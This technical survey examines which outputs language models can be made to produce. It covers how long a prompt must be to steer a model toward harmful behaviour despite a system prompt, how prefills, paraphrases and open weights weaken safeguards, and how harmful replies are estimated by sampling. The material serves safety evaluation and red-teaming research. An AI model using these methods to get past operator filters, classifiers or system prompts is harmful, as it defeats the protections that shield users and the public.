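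These searches give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt. When the researchers replaced GCG with a random search, they found slightly worse prompts but the same pattern. Schwarzschild and colleagues also report that optimised prompts can elicit any output, including text the model never saw in training, if the prompts don't have to be shorter than the output.

Forcing an exact output can take many more input tokens than counting requires. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, replaced tokens at the start of an existing text to force a chosen continuation. In a model with 70 million parameters, this took about eight controlled tokens for each output token, although counting requires only one. Fort chose the replacement tokens by greedy search, so a better search might need fewer.

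*GenCtrl* provides a test, with a statistical guarantee, of which kinds of output a model can produce. The researchers sort outputs into N kinds, draw m prompts at random and record which kinds appear. If a kind has a probability of at least p under this procedure, the chance of missing it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such kind is at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten kinds and p = 0.05, 104 prompts keep this chance below 5%. The guarantee covers only the chosen way of drawing prompts, so the test would probably miss a kind that only one prompt in a million elicits.

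The researchers asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the models could reliably reach every level within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The researchers had checked by hand that some input produced the requested levels, so the failures show that this way of asking was unreliable, not that those levels were unreachable.

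In a separate test of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models could reach more levels of formality. But on a scale from 0 to 1, even the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

### What a longer window changes

GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens and produces up to 128,000 output tokens. There are V^922,000 prompts of the maximum length but only V^128,000 outputs, so counting no longer excludes any output within the model's limit. Claude Fable 5.2's prompt and output share a window of one million tokens, so an output of n tokens leaves room for a prompt of 1,000,000 − n tokens. Counting therefore excludes some outputs only when n is above 500,000.

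Many prompts can lead to the same output, so having enough prompts does not guarantee that every output is reachable. For example, a model that refused every request in the same words would produce only one output, however long its context window was.

Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of greedy outputs stays finite even if prompts can be arbitrarily long. Their proof treats a prompt as a distribution of input vectors and assumes that the model cannot distinguish distributions that are close enough together. But outputs must be extremely long before this limit guarantees that greedy decoding cannot produce some of them. With vectors of 1,000 entries, each between −r and r, and a precision ε as coarse as r itself, the formula gives a length of about 10^698 tokens, far longer than any context window.

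Meyer and colleagues also tested copying by fine-tuning models to repeat random strings of up to 50 tokens and then giving them longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that differed between models, then dropped abruptly. They take this as a sign that every transformer has a limit that no prompt length can overcome. This is weak evidence, because the models were fine-tuned only on short strings and tested with one prompt format. Failure to copy a string from one prompt does not show that every other prompt would fail.

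Window length matters even less for eliciting a kind of behaviour if Wolf and colleagues' mixture theorem applies, because by their estimates a prompt of two to seven sentences is enough. At 25 tokens per sentence, seven sentences take up 175 tokens, or about 0.02% of GPT-6 Astra's input limit. About 37,000 such sentences would fit, and at 5 nats of evidence each, they could overcome a starting weight as small as 10^(−80,000) for the harmful component. If the theorem's assumptions fail, a longer window may not help at all.

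### Long prompts that become hard to tell apart

Longer windows add prompts, but a model may not be able to distinguish all of them. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once. They prove that the two sequences' final vectors at the last position become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, assuming that the effect of position information fades to zero as the distance between tokens increases. The model computes the next token's logits from these vectors. They call this convergence representational collapse.

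This happens because attention takes averages. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token and reads a zero followed by n ones. Its average is n/(n + 1), and adding another one changes it to (n + 1)/(n + 2). With n = 5, the averages are 0.833 and 0.857, which remain distinct in bfloat16. With n = 50, they are 0.9804 and 0.9808, and bfloat16 rounds both to 0.98047. Any later calculation that uses only this number gives the same result for both sequences.

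In Gemma 7B, the final vectors for two strings of ones that differed by a single digit were almost indistinguishable at machine precision once the strings had about 50 digits. The vectors converged more slowly when the digits varied. Inserting a comma after every third digit in a long string of ones kept the vectors well apart.

The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. A hint that the answer might not be a one improved the results considerably, so the model could still use some information about the final digit.

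*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* seems to contradict this, because it proves that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors. The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. In exact arithmetic, this function is smooth enough (real-analytic) that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers construct weights for which the distance is positive, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore avoid that set with probability one, and the researchers prove that gradient descent does not move them into it.

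The theorem fails if two tokens have identical input vectors, because replacing one token with the other then has no effect on the model's computation. Random initialisation makes identical vectors practically impossible in exact arithmetic, but rounding can produce them. If a model uses the same vectors for input and output, rounding that makes two tokens' output vectors identical would also make the model compute the same result for any prompts that differ only in those tokens.

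The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code and found no pair in which both prompts had the same final vector. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none matched. They also found no matches after rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits.

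The two results are compatible. Two vectors can move closer together as prompts grow without ever becoming equal in exact arithmetic. The tests also used different prompts, and a random sample of web text is unlikely to contain two strings of ones that differ by a single digit. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly notes that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary inputs but can be when the inputs are restricted to language.

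Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how close LLaMA-3 and Qwen models come to giving different prompts the same vector. No two sampled prompts shared a vector at full precision or when the model's internal values had 8 bits. With 4 bits, a modest number did, mostly in the deeper layers. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, the distance between the vectors, divided by the number of tokens that differed, shrank as the context grew.

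On a real computer, some different prompts must produce the same final vector if prompts can be long enough. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each prompt token carries about 17 bits, so prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber the possible vectors. Two prompts with the same final vector get the same logits for the first output token. Their later tokens can still differ, because attention also uses the vectors that the model computed at earlier positions.

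Different vectors do not guarantee different outputs either, because a model could satisfy the injectivity theorem and still answer every prompt with the same refusal. Representational collapse reduces what long prompts add to the reachable set but removes nothing from it, because a user with a million-token window can still send a ten-token prompt.

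## Fixed system prompts and settings the user cannot change

A million-token window allows an enormous number of possible prompts, but the user of a hosted service writes only part of the text in it. The operator supplies the system prompt, and the service's software inserts role markers, which are special tokens that mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. The operator also chooses the decoding rule and may filter the output.

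How much a person controls depends on how they reach the model. Developers send requests through an API, an interface for programs. In Anthropic's API, a request has a separate field for the system prompt and labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant.

| Who controls it? | Chatbot user | Developer using an API | Person running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | yes | yes | yes |
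| System prompt | no | yes | yes |
| Role markers | no | no | yes |
| Start of the model's reply | no | on some models | yes |
| Temperature and truncation | rarely | on some models | yes |
| Output filter | no | no | yes |

A proof that some token sequence elicits an output may not apply to a chatbot user, whose text always follows a system prompt. Suppose token E has a logit of 6 in contexts that begin with one particular token, which is enough to make E the most likely next token, and a logit of −20 in all other contexts. If the system prompt begins with a different token, the user cannot create a context in which E's logit is 6.

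We cannot determine by counting whether this happens in a real model. A 2,000-token system prompt leaves 998,000 positions in a million-token window, so the permitted prompts still far outnumber the outputs of any ordinary length.

The role markers weaken the existence proofs more directly. Jiang and Haghtalab's fixed-point argument still works after a fixed system prompt, because attention to fixed text adds a vector of limited length. But the argument requires a free choice of the input vector at the last position, and on a chat service that position usually holds the marker that opens the model's reply. The user's text can affect the result there only through attention, so the argument no longer applies, though that doesn't show that any output is unreachable.

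### How a system prompt lengthens the guaranteed prompt

Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends their mixture theorem to a model with a fixed system prompt. A system prompt that the better-behaved source P₊ would write is evidence against the ill-behaved source P₋, so the user's text has to outweigh it. For a system prompt of m sentences, the theorem guarantees that some prompt of this length steers the model towards P₋:

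(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β + (β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

The first term is the length that Theorem 1 gives without a system prompt. In the second term, β′ is an upper limit on how many nats of evidence for P₊ each sentence of the system prompt supplies on average. Each of the user's sentences supplies at least β nats of evidence for P₋ on average, so β′/β of them are enough to cancel one sentence of the system prompt.

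The square-root term allows for a system prompt with unusually strong evidence for P₊. The variance of the evidence is at most σ² per sentence, so the standard deviation for m sentences is at most σ√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the total exceeds its average by more than σ√(m/δ) with a probability of at most δ. The final 1 leaves room for an opening bad sentence, because the theorem assumes a reliable difference between P₋ and P₊ only after such a sentence. (The published formula has log 1/δ in place of log 1/ε, which makes no difference when the two are equal.)

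For a system prompt of 20 sentences, with log 1/α = 30, β = 20, β′ = 30, σ = 7 and ε = δ = 0.1, the ratio β′/β is 1.5 and σ/β is 0.35.

| What the user's text has to overcome | Nats | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting weight of P₋ | 30 | 1.5 |
| Required closeness to P₋ (log 1/ε + log 4) | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Average evidence from the system prompt | 600 | 30 |
| Allowance for chance | 99 | 4.9 |
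| Opening bad sentence | | 1 |
| Total | 733 | 37.6 |

The guaranteed prompt is about 38 sentences long with the system prompt, compared with 1.7 without it. At 25 tokens per sentence, that is 950 tokens, or about 0.1% of a million-token window. If Claude Opus 4's 1,700-word system prompt amounts to 100 sentences, the same formula gives a guaranteed prompt of about 164 sentences, or 0.4% of the window.

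These values of β, β′ and σ are close to what Wolf and colleagues measured by comparing Llama 2 13B chat with its ill-behaved fine-tuned copy. Elsewhere, they put β′/β at 2 to 3. With a ratio of 3, the 20-sentence system prompt would raise the guaranteed length to about 68 sentences.

The formula gives a length at which some prompt is certain to work, but a much shorter one may work too, so a longer guaranteed length does not necessarily mean better protection. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. In the example, an operator could make the guarantee inapplicable by capping messages at 30 sentences, but a prompt within that limit might still work.

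The theorem also needs more assumptions than Theorem 1. P₋ must stay distinguishable from P₊ after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and every bad sentence must be more likely under P₋ than under P₊, whatever comes before it. The researchers partly checked the first assumption by giving both models a neutral text followed by a bad sentence, and β stayed at about 20.

The assumption that the system prompt is a random sample from P₊ is harder to accept. Real system prompts are instructions, and developers train models to follow them. An instruction to discuss only cooking might restrict a model in a way that shifting weight between two sources does not capture.

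In the 2023 experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, adding the model's default system prompt delayed the change in behaviour by only about one sentence. With the values above, even a one-sentence system prompt would add 3.6 sentences to the guaranteed length, so the measured delay is well within the theorem's limit. But the experiment tested one old model, and the researchers ran it themselves, so their prompts could include role markers, which a hosted service would normally insert itself.

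### When the model's own replies count against the user

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies stay in the context. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a racist statement and gets a refusal. The refusal is evidence for P₊, so it makes the model less likely to comply later.

Their Theorem 3 covers this case. If the model has given n replies of r sentences each, the user's guaranteed total is the length from Theorem 1 plus

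n × [(β′/β) × r + (σ/β) × √(nr/δ) + 1]

With the same values, no system prompt and five replies of four sentences each, the total is about 61 sentences, up from 1.7 for a single message. Each reply adds 6 sentences for its average evidence, 4.9 for chance and 1 for an opening bad sentence. The theorem requires the assumptions of Theorem 2 and that the limit β′ also hold after texts that end in a bad sentence.

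### Who sets the decoding rule

Many hosted models no longer let developers choose how tokens are sampled. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. The restriction began before GPT-6. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that the model supports only a temperature of 1.

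Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for Anthropic's Ruby library, lists top-k and top-p as deprecated because models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not support them. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic's API returns an error if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. The table also includes two sets of limits on Amazon's Bedrock service: those AWS lists for Claude Fable 5.1, and those in AWS's *Request and Response* for an older model.

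| Model | What a developer can set |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Neither temperature nor top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p, only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developers should omit all three |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | A temperature of 1 or a top-p of 0.99, but not both; no top-k |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Default values only |
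| Claude Haiku 4.5 on Bedrock | Temperature or top-p, but not both |

A fixed top-p of 0.99 would remove D and E in the five-token example, but either token can be sampled again if a prompt makes it likely. Wolf and colleagues also expect the prompts from Theorem 1 to work under greedy decoding and top-p, because such a prompt moves the whole distribution towards P₋.

The restrictions also make rare outputs harder to study. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove the options that return log-probabilities when reasoning is on. Without those values, a tester who never sees a token cannot easily tell whether its probability is zero or just small.

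Operators can also change the sampling in other ways. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that text from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. On Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. This implies that Sonnet 4.6 still accepts such values and suggests that the watermark depends on how the software samples tokens.

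### Writing the start of the reply

Some APIs accept a prefill, which is text that the developer writes as the start of the model's reply. Developers have used prefills to fix an answer's format, for example by starting it with an opening brace so that the model continues with structured data. The model does not sample the supplied tokens, so their probabilities are no longer multiplied into the probability of the output. If the first three tokens of a text have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rest has a probability of one half given those tokens, the model writes the whole text about once in 2,000 attempts. When the developer supplies those three tokens, the model completes the text in about half of its attempts.

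Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 return an error if a request contains a prefill, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can do so too. Fable 5.2 can always reason before it answers, and developers cannot turn this off. When it reasons, the answer depends on text that the user did not write.

The user has little control over the reasoning after the model writes it. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and ignores it if an unlinked account sends it back. According to the release notes, Fable 5.2 also rejects a request that edits the system prompt or an earlier message and then returns reasoning from a later turn. Users therefore cannot give the model many conversations that could be written as token sequences.

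These limits don't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights. They can omit the system prompt, place the role markers anywhere, write the start of the reply, and turn truncation off, even if the publisher recommends other sampling settings. Truncation therefore doesn't stop them from eliciting an output from an open-weight model, although the sampler's random numbers and arithmetic may still need to be precise enough to select it.

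### Zeros that hold after every prompt

Top-k and top-p remove different tokens depending on the prompt. An operator can also mask tokens by a fixed rule, which can make an output impossible whatever the prompt.

Grammar-constrained decoding is one way to do this. It uses a grammar, which is a formal description of the permitted texts. Before each token is chosen, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a permitted text and masks the rest. If only B and D fit in the five-token example, B's probability rises to 0.982 and D's to 0.018. If only E fits, E becomes certain, so masking can force an unlikely output as well as prevent a likely one.

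Masking can also change the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. Suppose a model starts a text with X 70% of the time and with Y 30% of the time. After X, only 1% of its continuations fit the grammar, and after Y, 90% do. Without a mask, only 2.5% of the texts that fit the grammar would start with X (0.007 out of 0.277). But if the software masks one token at a time, it allows both X and Y at the first step, so 70% of the texts start with X and then continue in a way that the model would rarely produce without the mask.

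Anthropic offers a strict mode, which guarantees that the inputs a model writes for a software tool match a given format. An example in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* defines a tool whose input must have exactly one field, a text field called "summary". Under that guarantee, an input with a second field has a probability of zero, whatever the prompt. But the summary can be any text, so the format hardly limits what the model can express.

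A stricter output format limits what a user can elicit. If a system can output only "approve" or "reject", no prompt can elicit a recipe for a weapon, and nobody has to search over prompts to establish that. The user may still be able to elicit the wrong answer.

Operators of open-ended chatbots cannot list every permitted reply, but they can ban particular tokens or strings. Banning a single token often fails to remove a word, because other tokens can spell it. To block the word, the system must compare the text so far with the banned string and mask any token that would complete it.

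Some software bans a token by subtracting a large number, such as 100, from its logit instead of masking it. A token that was 10 nats above all the others would then be 90 nats below the highest of them. Its probability is still positive in float32, but a sampler whose random noise can close a gap of at most 19.4 nats will never pick it.

After a string is banned, the same meaning can still be expressed in other words. If a set of instructions has ten sentences, each with three possible wordings, there are 59,049 versions, and a list of banned strings would have to cover them all. The list would also block harmless text, since banning the word "arsenic" would block advice on testing well water for it.

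Operators therefore also use classifiers, programs that judge what a text is about. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, classifiers check the output of GPT-5.6 models for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the models generate it. The safeguards can block a request or pause the output for several seconds, and they occasionally interfere with legitimate work. Claude Fable 5.2 also has safety classifiers. A refusal can come before any output or partway through, when the user may already have received the beginning of the text.

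If a classifier always blocks a text before the user sees any of it, that text has zero probability in the deployed distribution, even if a prompt gives it a probability of 1 in the model distribution. But the classifier keeps a harmful meaning from the user only to the extent that it detects the texts that express it.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful replies and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million replies, it blocks 990 harmful ones and lets 10 through. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless replies, so only 9% of the blocked replies are harmful. A stricter classifier would let fewer than 10 harmful replies through but block more harmless ones.

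Error rates also differ between subjects. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals that arrive before any output, but only in three categories, including biology, where it had measured few false positives.

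## How rare an output can be and still occur in practice

Whether an output occurs in practice depends on its probability and the number of attempts. An output with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of appearing at least once in n independent attempts. For small p, this chance is close to 1 − e^(−np), which is about 63% when p is 1/n and 95% when p is 3/n. We can call an output practically reachable in n attempts if its probability is at least about 3/n.

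The same ratio limits what a tester can conclude after finding nothing. The largest p that would still give n failures in a row 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≤ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is an upper limit on p with 95% confidence. In an example from Wu and colleagues, 8,192 failures are consistent with a success probability of up to 0.000366, or about 1 in 2,700.

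The table compares two outputs that both have positive probability.

| Probability | Chance of at least one in 10,000 samples | Expected number in a billion queries | Chance of at least one in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−7) | 0.001 | 100 | practically 1 |
| 10^(−40) | 10^(−36) | 10^(−31) | 10^(−31) |

A test of 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss both outputs, but only the more likely one would turn up after release. If an output never appears in the test, the tester can be 95% confident that its probability p is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300,000 cases in a billion queries. To show with the same confidence that a billion queries would produce fewer than one case on average, the tester would need about 3 billion samples without a case.

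*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a reply with a probability of 10^(−7) would occur about 250 times a day. A reply with a probability of 10^(−40) would take, on average, about 10^28 years to appear.

These calculations use the same p for every prompt, but the probability of a harmful reply varies between prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 1% chance of eliciting it and the others have none. The average is again 10^(−7), so a billion prompts from users would produce about 100 cases. But someone who found one of the bad prompts would need to try it only about 300 times to be 95% sure of getting the harmful reply. A tester who tried 10,000 different prompts would have about a 10% chance of including a bad one, and would probably get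 a harmless reply even if they did.

### Correct answers that only repeated sampling finds

To measure what a model can produce in practice, Wu and colleagues sampled a fixed number of answers to each question. The model's empirical support is the set of questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct. They used this measure to study whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets a model solve new problems or only makes solutions it could already produce more likely.

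They sampled answers from models before and after this training, usually between 1,024 and 8,192 per question. The table gives the results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA.

| Which model found a correct answer? | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the original model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Training mostly made existing solutions easier to sample. A ProRL model solved 96% of the hard graph-colouring puzzles in one attempt, while the original model needed up to 2,048 attempts for each. On puzzles about family relationships, the ProRL model solved 84% in one attempt, compared with 14% for the original model. But with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the ProRL model solved only 88%, and the original model solved them all.

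A model may still be able to answer a lost question, since 8,192 failures are compatible with a success probability of 1 in 2,700. Some questions may also have changed category by luck, because a model with a success probability near 1/n on a question can easily get it right once in one run and never in the next. But luck alone would not favour losses over gains, and losses were more common in all eight model comparisons. Wu and colleagues also warn that with thousands of attempts, even a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer can affect the counts.

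Rewarding correct answers does not have to cause these losses. If training reached the optimum with a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, it would multiply the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least one. The original model could then never outperform the trained one, however many attempts both were given. Real training adjusts one set of weights for all questions at once, and Wu and colleagues do not isolate which part of training causes the losses. In a comparison on one model and one set of training problems, supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss on any of six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning caused a net loss on four.

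Developers who train a model on its own samples face the same limit on how many samples they can draw. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that it takes on the order of 1/p samples to make a correct answer with a small probability p likely, and that further training on the stored samples cannot replace answers that never appeared. In *MINTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) use a second model to insert short corrections, so that the first reaches correct answers it would seldom sample alone.

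### Harmful replies that greedy decoding misses

The same pattern appears with harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without any jailbreak. For each request, they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1, and had another model judge whether each reply was harmful.

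| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding, but repeated sampling reveals a difference. For each request to which Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful reply, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the probability of such a reply.

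The judge's mistakes could inflate the right-hand column. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even for a safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the error rate is lower, at most about 1 in 50,000 for that model's replies if errors are equally likely on every request. The rate could be higher for other models, whose replies may be harder to judge.

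Rewording a request often mattered far more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^(−12) with the original wording and 0.0015 with the most harmful paraphrase. At these rates, a user would need about 200 billion attempts on average with the original wording and about 700 with the paraphrase. For another request, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Plain sampling could not confirm the smallest estimates, but when the researchers sampled replies to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful replies appeared sooner.

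### Scoring a text that the tester already has

A tester can compute the probability of a particular text without sampling. Running the model once on the prompt followed by the text gives the log-probability of each token given everything before it. Adding these up over the text's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole text.

Suppose the text has 100 tokens. If the average log-probability per token is −0.1 nats, the total is −10, which is a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If the average is −1, the total is −100, which is a probability of about 4 × 10^(−44). Scoring the text takes equally long in both cases, but repeated sampling would produce the first text within a day and would, in practice, never produce the second.

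Researchers use this method to measure how much training text a model has memorised. They split a passage from the training data into an opening and a continuation, and ask whether the opening makes the model produce the exact continuation. Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that the usual test tries this only once, with greedy decoding. They instead call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts have a chance of at least p of producing the continuation. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts needed is

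n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For q = 0.01, that is 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance.

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that sampling often produces. Suppose a continuation has 50 tokens, of which 49 are the model's most likely choice, with a probability of 0.99 each, and one is its second most likely, with a probability of 0.45. Greedy decoding always picks a different token at that position, so it never produces the continuation. Plain sampling produces it in 27.5% of attempts, and at least once in ten attempts with a probability of 96%. Hayes and colleagues warn that developers' reports based on greedy decoding could therefore differ substantially from what users can extract.

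To get the deployed probability under top-k, the tester checks each token's rank and divides its probability by the total probability of the k tokens that remain. In the five-token example with k = 3, the text A, B, C has a probability of 0.00634 in the model distribution and 0.00643 in the deployed one, while A, D, A drops from 0.0023 to zero. Summing log-probabilities from the unmodified softmax would therefore give a nearly correct result for A, B, C but a badly wrong one for A, D, A.

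Scoring also works for models that generate text by filling in blanks. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to these models by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills it in.

A passage with one changed comma would fail an exact-match test, so Hayes and colleagues also define a version that accepts approximate copies. The problem is larger for harmful content, because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. The probability of one wording is only a lower limit on the probability that the model conveys the content.

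### Unlearning and random sampling

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. It lowers the material's probability but not to zero, so a model can fully pass a test that uses greedy decoding even though users can still elicit the material in practice. Suppose a model refuses to state a supposedly forgotten fact 98% of the time and states it 2% of the time. Greedy decoding might always give the refusal, but a user who asked 100 times with sampling would have an 87% chance of seeing the fact at least once.

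Angell and colleagues credit earlier work by Scholten and colleagues with showing that tests of unlearning and alignment should take this randomness into account. That work used plain sampling, so the 3/n limit applies to it. If 1,000 attempts produce no leak, the leak rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330.

### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what a large number of queries will produce from a much smaller test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and each gets one reply, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

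1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for most of this risk, so the forecast depends on how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For a broad class of distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the highest score among n queries rises linearly with log n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. Equivalently, −log p for the top query falls by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. The factor is 2 in the invented example below.

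| Number of queries | −log p of the top query | Elicitation probability of the top query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00000011 | −2.77 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.00034 | −2.08 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.018 | −1.39 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.135 | −0.69 |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful reply. But by extrapolating the trend in the scores, the developer could predict that among 100,000 queries, one would elicit a harmful reply in more than 10% of attempts.

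To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results from samples of up to 90,000 and simulated deployments of up to 500,000. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

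| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one case, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some misses must have been very large. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the highest probability is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

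Most of these tests measured the log-probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, so they did not count other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searching for the key word anywhere in the reply. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. But this test covered much larger probabilities, which are easier to estimate, and the forecasts were correct only 75% of the time about whether the highest value would exceed one half.

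The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but a deployment of a billion queries is six orders larger than a test of 1,000. They also assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the prompt breaks that assumption, and the Grok-3 paraphrases show how much even rewording without adversarial intent can change the probability.

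### Estimating replies too rare to sample

Jones and colleagues' method needs an elicitation probability for each query, which is expensive to measure by plain sampling when it is small. They suggest importance sampling as a cheaper way, and Angell and colleagues use it. The tester samples from a different model, the proposal, that produces the rare output more often, and then corrects for the difference. If P is the distribution under study, Q is the proposal, and h(y) is 1 for harmful replies and 0 for the rest, then

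Σ_y P(y) × h(y) = Σ_y Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y)

The left side is the probability we want. The right side is an average over samples from Q, in which each harmful reply is weighted by P(y)/Q(y).

Suppose harmful replies have a total probability of 10^(−7) under P and 0.1 under Q, and Q makes each one a million times as likely. Of 1,000 samples from Q, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 10^(−6). The estimate is 100 × 10^(−6) / 1,000, or 10^(−7), with a typical error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about a billion samples to be as accurate.

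The method requires Q(y) to be positive for every harmful reply that P can produce. An untruncated softmax guarantees that, but as with elicitation, a positive probability may be too small to help. If half of the harmful probability under P belongs to replies that Q produces only once in a billion samples, a run of 1,000 samples will nearly always miss them and give an estimate of about half the true value. About once in a million runs, it will include one of them and give an estimate about 500,000 times the true value. The estimates average out to the true value only over many millions of runs, which is more than any tester will do.

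Angell and colleagues made their proposals by adding a vector to the model's internal state to make refusal less likely. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mixed the two models' probabilities and switched back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also used the estimates to forecast risk in Jones and colleagues' sense. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests, they got a good prediction of the highest elicitation probability among the rest.

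In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study much rarer outputs. They make the proposal by changing the weights of a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common. They penalize the copy for moving away from the original model, and strengthen the penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. The training needs no examples of the rare output, which plain sampling might take years to produce.

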